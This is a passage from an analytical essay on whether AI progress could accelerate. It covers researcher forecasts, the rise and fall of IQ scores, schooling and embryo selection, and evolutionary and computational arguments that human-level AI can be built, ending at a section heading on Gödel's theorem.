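Researchers were taking the prospect seriously before METR's report. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them, from several universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to move gradually from assisting researchers to developing AI on its own, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they have chosen to work on the technology and often own shares in their employer. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable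 research systems for internal use, much as Anthropic did with the three models in METR's data.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about the argument that a feedback loop could develop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those who answered gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Respondents also gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

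The answers depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, the date for a 50 per cent chance of machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The respondents evidently had no settled forecast.

Their forecasts for particular tasks are easier to score. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and language models could do so three or four years before that. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by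 about 2022, but none could by then. Because they were too cautious about writing and mathematics and too hopeful about physical work, it would be a mistake to correct their forecasts by making every date earlier.

The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised closer observers. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast one of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026. METR's range starts at about 1.3.

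## Technology and human cognition

Technology could improve human minds as well as machines. People have benefited from schools, medicine and better food for more than a century, and the tools they think with have improved even faster. If the exponential progress of technology extended to intelligence in general, human ability should show some of that progress. Psychologists have measured that ability for over a hundred years. Average scores rose for most of the twentieth century but have since fallen in several countries.

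### The rise in IQ scores

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people of about the same age. Testers set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A new sample drawn some years later usually does better on the old test than the original sample did. James Flynn documented this rise systematically in the 1980s, and it is now called the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that put it at about three points a decade over the past century. Some countries gained 7 or 8 points a decade, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*.

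A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points in a century, or two standard deviations. By the norms of 2000, the average person of 1900 would score about 70, roughly where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Most people in 1900 ran farms, shops and households competently, so the tests can't be measuring quite what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

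Psychologists also dispute whether the Flynn effect is a rise in g, or general cognitive ability. This statistical factor summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Each part of an IQ test has a g-loading, which is how closely it follows that factor. If the Flynn effect were simply a rise in g, scores should have risen most on the parts with the highest loadings. *To g or Not to g?* checked this with the scores of 1,187 American children, collected between 1957 and 1999. Scores on puzzle-like tasks had risen more than their loadings predicted, and scores on verbal tasks less. A rise in g therefore cannot account for the whole pattern, though g may still have risen somewhat.

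*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports later data from Austria, covering air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Verbal fluency scores rose by 0.32 points a year between 1992 and 2016, while verbal analogies scores fell by 0.30. The sample had only about 200 people, in two unusual occupations, but it's hard to see how a change in one general ability could raise one verbal score and lower the other.

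A steady rise in IQ can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. But no change of scale that keeps people in the same order can turn a fall into a rise.

### The reversal in Norway

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found IQ scores had started to fall in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. The evidence from Norway is especially good because the army tested most young men and national registers show which of them were brothers.

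In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) used these records to compare brothers born between 1962 and 1991. The comparisons reproduced the entire pattern, including the rise, the turning point and the decline that began with men born after 1975. If the national average had fallen only because low-scoring families were having more children, or because immigration had changed the mix of families, younger brothers would still have scored about as well as older ones, apart from a small effect of birth order.

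This counts strongly against genetic explanations, at least in Norway. Some researchers have proposed a genetic explanation for a similar decline in Finland, suggesting that people with lower scores have had more children. The brothers' results point to something in the environment that changed over time within families, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their analysis doesn't identify it.

Technology is one possible cause of the decline in cognitive test scores. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s, about when men born after 1975 reached the army's tests. One group of researchers attributes the drop to digital tools that do people's calculations for them and to outdated vocabulary tests. If they are right, conscripts lost a skill they no longer needed, and their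 general intelligence may not have changed much. The earlier rise in scores may not reflect a change in general intelligence either, since schools and jobs may have given people more practice at the kind of puzzle that IQ tests contain.

### Schooling and drugs

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise a person's IQ score. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of its effect. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that their data came from over 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that starting school a year earlier raised scores by 5.23 points, an extra year of basic education by 2.06, and a year of higher education by 1.20.

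The estimates for basic education come from natural experiments. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in where they lived. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling, in a sample of over 100,000.

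The estimate for higher education is weaker because it comes from comparing people who had equal scores before some of them went to university. Every test score partly reflects luck. Of two teenagers with equal scores, the one who goes on to university was probably a little more able than the score suggested, and will tend to do better on a second test even if university adds nothing. Correcting for this error shrinks the apparent effect.

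Schooling can explain only part of the Flynn effect. If the average person got six more years of school over the century, at two IQ points per year, that would account for 12 of the 30 points gained. Schooling also can't grow exponentially for long. Doubling twelve years of school would keep people in class until they were about thirty, and the later years seem to add less than the early ones. Ritchie and two colleagues found that schooling improved particular skills rather than g, so even the gains so far may be narrower than the rise in IQ scores suggests.

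Stimulants do less for healthy adults than their reputation suggests. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a meta-analytic effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin. This does not mean a 21-point gain in IQ, because *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the same meta-analysis as finding some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function. A later meta-analysis, by Roberts and colleagues in 2020, found overall effects of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. It found no overall benefit from dextroamphetamine. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. The drugs' benefits also end when they wear off, so gains don't accumulate from year to year.

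### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection would influence which genes a child's brain develops from. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the clinic implants the one with the highest polygenic score for the chosen trait. This score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with that trait in a large sample of people.

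The expected IQ gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is s × e(n), where s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos and e(n) is how far, on average, the best of n random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. If the score explains a share r² of the variance in IQ in the population, then s = 15r/√2. The √2 appears because a couple's embryos have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. A score that explains four times as much of the variance therefore doubles the gain. The number of embryos matters much less, since e(n) is 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

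The formula shows why published projections differ so much.

| Accuracy of the score | s, in IQ points | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of variance, a score from 2019 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| A recent commercial score, as measured between siblings | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| 33% of variance, an estimate for all common variants | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 19.8 |
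| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, projected the 11.5 points in the last row. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their method. They simulated ten million couples, assuming that siblings differed by a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the clinic could identify the best embryo. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used real genomes and the scores then available, and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and about 2.5 from five, the typical number from one IVF cycle. Nearly all the difference between the two projections comes from the accuracy of the score. Karavani and colleagues also say that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten, but they use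 an approximate formula in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. The exact values give 2.1 times.

Scores have improved since 2019. The developers of the commercial score in the table report that it explains about 16 per cent of the variation in a short reasoning test, or somewhat less when they compare siblings. That would roughly double the 2019 gain, to between 4 and 6 points. If the developers are right that the short test understates the score's link with general ability, the gain from ten embryos could be about 7 points. They haven't disclosed how they built the score, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best possible predictor of this kind. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9.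 The 7-point estimate exceeds the lower limit, so either that limit is too low or the commercial figures are slightly too high.

Real clinics would get less, because some embryos don't survive freezing and others fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of IVF patients and got gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points using the scores available in 2016. The result for any one child is very uncertain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance. Their child would have an expected IQ of 106, but about a one in four chance of falling below 100. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism.

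Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes from repeating embryo selection without waiting for children to grow up. Laboratories would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine those into new embryos, and select again. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. If it worked, each round would add some IQ points but use up genetic variation, so the total gain would eventually level off. The process would be closer to breeding than to engineering, since laboratories would choose among genetic variants without designing a brain.

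### Better tools and better minds

Taking a tool away tests whether it improved people's minds or only what they could do while they had it. An improved mind keeps its advantage without the tool.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how practising with AI affected the mathematics scores of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. During practice, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some had only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those with only books, apparently because many had asked it for answers. The students with the tutoring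 version did about as well as those with only books, despite their much higher practice scores.

A trial from January 2026 found something similar in adults. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

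AI can also teach. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the tutor's designers had supplied it with worked solutions and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. The test also came straight after the lesson. The results of the three trials are probably compatible, since people seem to learn from AI only when they do the thinking themselves. None of the trials followed people long enough to show a lasting change in general ability.

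Brain-computer interfaces might blur the line between tool and mind, but so far they mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. In 2021 a paralysed man wrote about 18 words a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2023 a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly reached 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, although the computer got about one word in four wrong. A system described in 2024 was about 97 per cent accurate at roughly 32 words a minute. Progress has been fast, but these systems decode attempted speech or writing, so they are approaching a natural limit, which for speech is the roughly 160 words a minute of ordinary conversation. *SRG 4*, a study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that such implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. Eyes and ears already deliver more information than people can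 use, so a faster connection wouldn't necessarily make anyone think faster.

### Why machines might do better

The human record is strong evidence against the broadest form of the trend claim, that better technology makes every kind of intelligence grow exponentially. During the twentieth century, computing improved by many orders of magnitude, while average IQ scores rose by perhaps 30 points. The meaning of those scores is disputed, and some countries have since lost part of the gain.

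The history of human cognition is much weaker evidence about machines than about people. Technology has mostly changed what surrounds the human brain, but the brain has stayed within biological limits on its size and speed. Engineers can enlarge an artificial network or run it on faster chips. They can also copy a trained network, while children have to learn from the beginning what their parents already know. A human generation takes about 25 years, and AI companies now replace their leading models within months.

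Cheap copies also make selection more useful. A developer can run a model a thousand times on a problem with a checkable answer and keep the best attempt, while a couple usually has about five embryos to choose from. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, going from ten to a thousand still only about doubles the advantage of the best one, but the price of a thousand attempts falls with the price of computation. Machines could therefore keep improving long after a biological method had run out of embryos or time, though they would still face any limit that comes from the problem itself, such as ideas that get harder to find or experiments that take a fixed time to run.

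## What the evolution of brains shows about building minds

Moravec and Chalmers both argue that engineers should be able to produce something as intelligent as a human, because evolution did so without a plan. Moravec compares AI with aviation, because birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people learned to fly.

### Possible and within reach

Chalmers argues from two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical processes. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, within centuries. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

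The argument supports the conclusion that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible, since one example is enough to show this and the brain is one, unless some part of its working isn't mechanical. A single example is much weaker evidence that such a machine is within reach, because a design that works may exist and still take more than a lifetime to find.

Both conclusions could be true even if the engineering claim is false. Chalmers doubted that anyone would write a mind directly as a program, and expected more from machine learning, artificial evolution or copying a brain. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution to the feasibility of AI. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. If this argument succeeds, it shows that people can evolve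 a mind, which doesn't support the engineering claim. The argument from problem difficulty is that a blind search found intelligence, so the problem can't be very hard, and engineers will probably solve it by their own methods.

Only the argument from problem difficulty supports the engineering claim, and it also needs the premise that whatever is fairly easy for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this premise needs evidence from outside evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

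### The selection effect

Both arguments also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom object that the existence of humans is no evidence of this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

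The objection doesn't affect the first conclusion, since one success is enough to show that something is possible. But it casts doubt on the second, because no one could complete a search that succeeds only once in 10^1000 attempts.

Its force depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, a question philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who knows this finds herself in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

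The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that a person should reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers, such as all humans. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. If her room is one of the first ten, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails.

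Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

Under SIA the objection nearly disappears. If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers as there would be if it needed extreme luck, so SIA raises the odds of easy evolution by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom reckon that even if all other evidence favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that extreme luck wasn't needed. But SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because intelligence would then usually arise earlier than it did on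 Earth, and another civilisation might have settled here first.

SIA settles the matter with almost no evidence from fossils. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. An argument about engineering probably shouldn't depend on a rule this powerful. Under SSA alone, the objection stands, and the only useful evidence comes from facts that observers could have failed to find.

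### Octopuses and crows

Intelligent observers could live on a planet without echolocation, so finding it on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets like Earth or on all of them. Finding bats that echolocate makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago, and the ancestors of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a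 hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so it is probably not very hard for evolution to turn a worm-like creature into an animal as intelligent as a crow.

This evidence has three gaps. First, the animals may all have inherited something improbable from their common ancestor. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The worm's nervous system may have contained something equally important and much more improbable. Second, nervous systems themselves may have evolved only once, as Shulman and Bostrom treat them. Some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would make neurons seem less improbable, but others disagree. Third, crows and elephants may both have benefited from a later piece of luck,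 the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

Another gap is that a crow's intelligence may work in a way that evolution could not have extended to the human level. Similarly, chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can turn one into a scientist by making it larger.

Human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so. Humans became the dominant tool-users and outlasted all their close relatives.

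### Five locks in an hour

The dates of evolutionary events can also be used to get around the selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence evolved suspiciously late on Earth. It took more than 4 billion years, and by later estimates the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about another billion. If intelligence typically evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. It could typically take far longer than a planet stays habitable, since the rare successes would still fall within the time available. A typical time close to the planet's habitable lifetime would be a coincidence, so Carter concluded that intelligence never evolves on most planets like Earth.

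Carter and later Robin Hanson developed this into the "hard steps" model, in which evolution has to complete several steps in order, and each hard step would on average take longer than the planet lasts. Hanson compared this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. If only the people who finish in time report their results, all the hard locks appear to take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour, whether they take ten hours on average or a million years.

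In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. About four-fifths of Earth's habitable time had passed when humans appeared. Of the planets that complete all n steps while habitable, the share that finish at least that early is therefore 0.8^n. This share is 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven, about 1 per cent for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred.

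So human history can't have depended on hundreds of separate, extremely unlikely events. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But a sceptic needs only one hard step, because the model puts no limit on how improbable it was.

Researchers disagree about whether there were any hard steps. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied a statistical version of the model to the dates of major evolutionary transitions. They found that the typical waiting times probably exceed the lifetime of Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Daniel Mills and colleagues reject the model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They propose that complex life evolved without much further luck once conditions on Earth allowed it, for example once enough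 oxygen had built up in the air. Innovations that seem unique may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to whichever came first.

If Mills and colleagues are right, Carter's argument that intelligent life is rare fails, but so does the limit on the number of hard steps, since both come from the same model. On balance this helps the evolutionary argument, because computers don't need oxygen, so a delay caused by a lack of it is no reason to expect trouble in building a mind.

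Convergent evolution seems the most dependable reply to the objection, because it requires neither SIA nor a model of waiting times. It covers the long period from the first nervous systems to animals like crows. Evolution could still have needed extreme luck before then, but most of that luck wouldn't matter to engineers, who don't have to invent the living cell. It could also have needed extreme luck between apes and humans. If so, this was probably a single lucky event, and, as Deutsch noted, whatever separates humans from apes fits into a small genetic difference.

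### The cost of repeating the search

Computers could in principle repeat evolution's search, and several people have estimated how much computation that would take. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most of them no bigger than nematode worms, and that each one's nervous system performed about 10^4 operations per second, or 10^25 per second for all of them together. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 operations. Worms account for most of it because there are so many of them. Today's humans perform nearly as many operations per second as all the worms, but no large brains existed for most of those 600 million years.

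The largest training run with a published estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. By Cotra's figures, that equals 50 seconds of evolution's computation, and repeating evolution's whole search would take 2 × 10^14 times as much.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons, mainly in insects, were alive at any time over a billion years. Simulating a neuron takes between 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. They conclude that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to finish the simulation in one year. Their inputs actually give a lower end of 10^34, which makes the total between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes a calculation by Matt Mahoney that covers all life, including bacteria. It assumes some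 10^31 cells, each copying a million DNA letters about every 10^6 seconds. Over 3 billion years, that makes 10^48 copying operations, or about 10^50 operations including protein production.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt convert the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into a number of operations. They get upper limits of 6 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 at that of the whole body. These draft figures are hard to accept as upper limits. Earth absorbs about 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 600 million years of sunlight would power about 10^47 operations, so a limit near 10^40 requires nearly all the energy to have gone to something other than these operations.

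The next table compares these totals with the largest published run. The last column assumes that budgets stay fixed and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years.

| What the estimate counts | Operations | Multiple of the largest run | Years at fivefold annual growth | Years from cheaper chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 | 19 | 90 |
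| Nervous systems, mostly worms | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 20 | 95 |
| Nervous systems, mostly insects, simplest neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 | 21 | 98 |
| DNA copying and protein production in all life | 10^50 | 2 × 10^23 | 33 | 155 |
| Nervous systems, mostly insects, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 | 35 | 165 |

Whether growth continues matters more here than the size of the estimate. The recent growth in training compute came mostly from larger budgets, which can't keep rising that fast for twenty years. If the largest published run cost $500 million, then even with chips a thousand times as cost-effective, a run of 10^41 operations would cost 10^20 dollars, nearly a million times the world's annual output.

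Cotra's forecast also included steady progress in algorithms, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains. If software efficiency tripled every year, cheaper chips and better software would together close Cotra's gap in about 23 years without larger budgets. But software would have to become tens of billions of times as efficient, and progress in training language models might not carry over to a search like evolution's.

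All these totals assume that evolution on Earth was not extremely lucky. If it was, one repetition would probably fail, and engineers would need many more. Epoch AI describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" that the computation which produced it is enough to produce general intelligence. Cotra estimated about a 10 per cent chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than evolution used, and thought 25 per cent defensible. Sarma and colleagues warn that influential forecasts based on computing power have had no independent validation.

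The totals for nervous systems also leave out the animals' environment. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence but disputes Cotra's estimate of the computation required. His main complaint is that it omits the computation needed to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to estimate this and made little progress. Evolution took place in a real environment, and simulating one in full physical detail would be hopeless. But simple games or abstract problems might be enough, and Shulman and Bostrom think the environment most like nature is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence.

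### Shortening the search

Evolution was not trying to produce intelligence, and much of what it did is irrelevant to anyone who is. Shulman and Bostrom and Cotra give several examples of waste that engineers could avoid:

- Much selection went into things like cell chemistry and the contest between parasites and immune systems.
- Intelligence costs energy and delays maturity, so selection often worked against it.
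- Whether an animal left offspring depended heavily on chance. A designed test could measure ability much more cleanly.
- Populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs.
- The same fatal mutations kept occurring, and lineages got stuck with designs that were only locally the best.

A search can also start partway through evolutionary history. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, looks for the starting point that best balances the complexity of the organisms an engineer must build against the time still needed to evolve intelligence. He suggests the first large multicellular organisms, which appeared about 3.5 billion years after Earth formed, though he judged complexity by eye. In the table, Mahoney's total for all life is a billion times Cotra's total for animals with neurons, which shows the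 advantage of starting late.

Gradient descent may save more computation than any of these. Testing a mutation shows only whether that one change helped. Gradient descent computes the effect of every weight on the error at once, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network. Testing each weight separately in a network with a hundred billion weights would take a hundred billion runs. Evolution can make progress without testing every possible change, so the real saving must be smaller, but it could still be many orders of magnitude.

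Nobody knows the total saving. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra offers some evidence that it is large. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level with about 10^23 operations. By her figures, that is less than one second of evolution at the time of the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. A game is much narrower than an animal's life, so this comparison overstates the machine's advantage. Language models are more general, but they learn from human text, which is already a product of evolution and culture.

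### What evolution supplied

A human brain learns with little computation. At 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 between birth and the age of 32. The largest published AI training run used 500 times as many. Machines also need more data. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Presumably, many of evolution's 10^41 operations went into making brains that learn quickly. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, an appendix to a course on AI safety, compares evolution to "pre-training", the long first stage in which a language model learns from text before its developers adapt it to particular uses.

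The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have supplied in this way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds about 6 × 10^9 bits. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which one a connection leads to. It has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, so a complete list would take at least 4 × 10^15 bits. The genome is around a million times too small to contain it. The worm *C. elegans*, in contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome could hold such a list thousands of times over.

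Zador argues that a significant part of what is in a human brain is innate, because newborn animals can do so much without practice. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. He argues that the genome contains compact wiring rules, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another, and that development applies them repeatedly. These rules can produce a brain that is ready to learn particular things, even though they can't determine every synapse. Cotra suggests that people may be born with, for example, a sense of what faces look like, how languages work and how objects move.

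In 2024 Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and rebuilt the networks from the compressed description. Without further training, some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

This partly supports the engineering claim, because it fits Kurzweil's inference that the brain's design is far simpler than the finished brain. The brain's wiring rules and a way of learning fit into about six billion binary digits, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. Turing guessed that his program would need one billion. But the objection that short instructions can be very hard to find still applies to Kurzweil's argument, and a genome also depends on a living cell to carry out its instructions.

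Cotra doubted that engineers could train a model with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. Mice have a genome about the same size as humans. If genome size determined how much computation training takes, training a model that had a fraction of a mouse's brainpower and learned new games quickly would have taken only about as much computation as training AlphaStar. Researchers had tried to make models that learn this quickly but had not succeeded by 2020.

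Today's AI developers write a description of the network and its training that is far shorter than a genome, and leave almost everything else to gradient descent. A single training run therefore has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, which may be partly why it needs so much data.

### Wings and livers

Aviation suggests that engineers needn't copy nature closely. Inventors who tried to flap artificial wings failed. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, but around 1800 George Cayley proposed using a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of power for thrust. The Wright brothers learned from birds, which twist their wingtips to balance, but they chose their wing shape by testing about two hundred models in a wind tunnel. In 1903 their aeroplane flew for less than a minute at a time. Ten years later, racing aeroplanes exceeded 200 kilometres an hour, faster than any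 bird in level flight.

Birds remain better than aircraft in other ways. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, which weighs about half a kilogram, flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing. No aircraft of that size can fly nearly as far. Cotra cites a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which artefacts typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Engineers may therefore match the brain's abilities well before they match its low energy use and production cost.

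Flight may also be an example that favors engineers. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a research plan published before it had any results, lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have faced. They include flying, but also the work of the liver, which no machine can take over for long. A wing has one main job and a simple measure of success, while a liver has hundreds of chemical jobs. Allen and Greaves in effect expected minds to resemble livers in this respect. The comparison is less discouraging for engineers if a mind can learn, because a network can acquire abilities that nobody has listed for it.

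Brains have also had to work within limits that don't apply to machines:

- Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and electrical signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.
- A human brain runs on about 20 watts, already a fifth of what the resting body uses, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.
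- A brain has to grow from a single cell, out of materials that the body can get from food.
- Every ancestor had to survive and reproduce, so evolution could never scrap a design and start again. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the voice box still runs down the neck into the chest and back up.

Engineers can also accept designs that would be useless to an animal, such as a system that draws megawatts and needs months of training before it can do anything. They therefore have more designs available than evolution did, although nobody knows how many of the additional ones would be intelligent.

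## Theoretical arguments that minds cannot be designed

The evolution of brains shows that minds are possible, but it doesn't show that people can design one. Several philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue from theory that people can't. If one of these arguments is sound, engineers can know before they try that they will fail.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Faster computers will never change this. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) treats most predictions that "no machine will ever do X" as naive or unimaginative, but makes an exception when X is computing a function that no Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can compute. Such a limit makes machines less capable than people only if people can exceed it. Nobody has found a person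 who can decide every case of Turing's problem, and mathematics alone can't establish whether people have such abilities.

### Gödel's theorem

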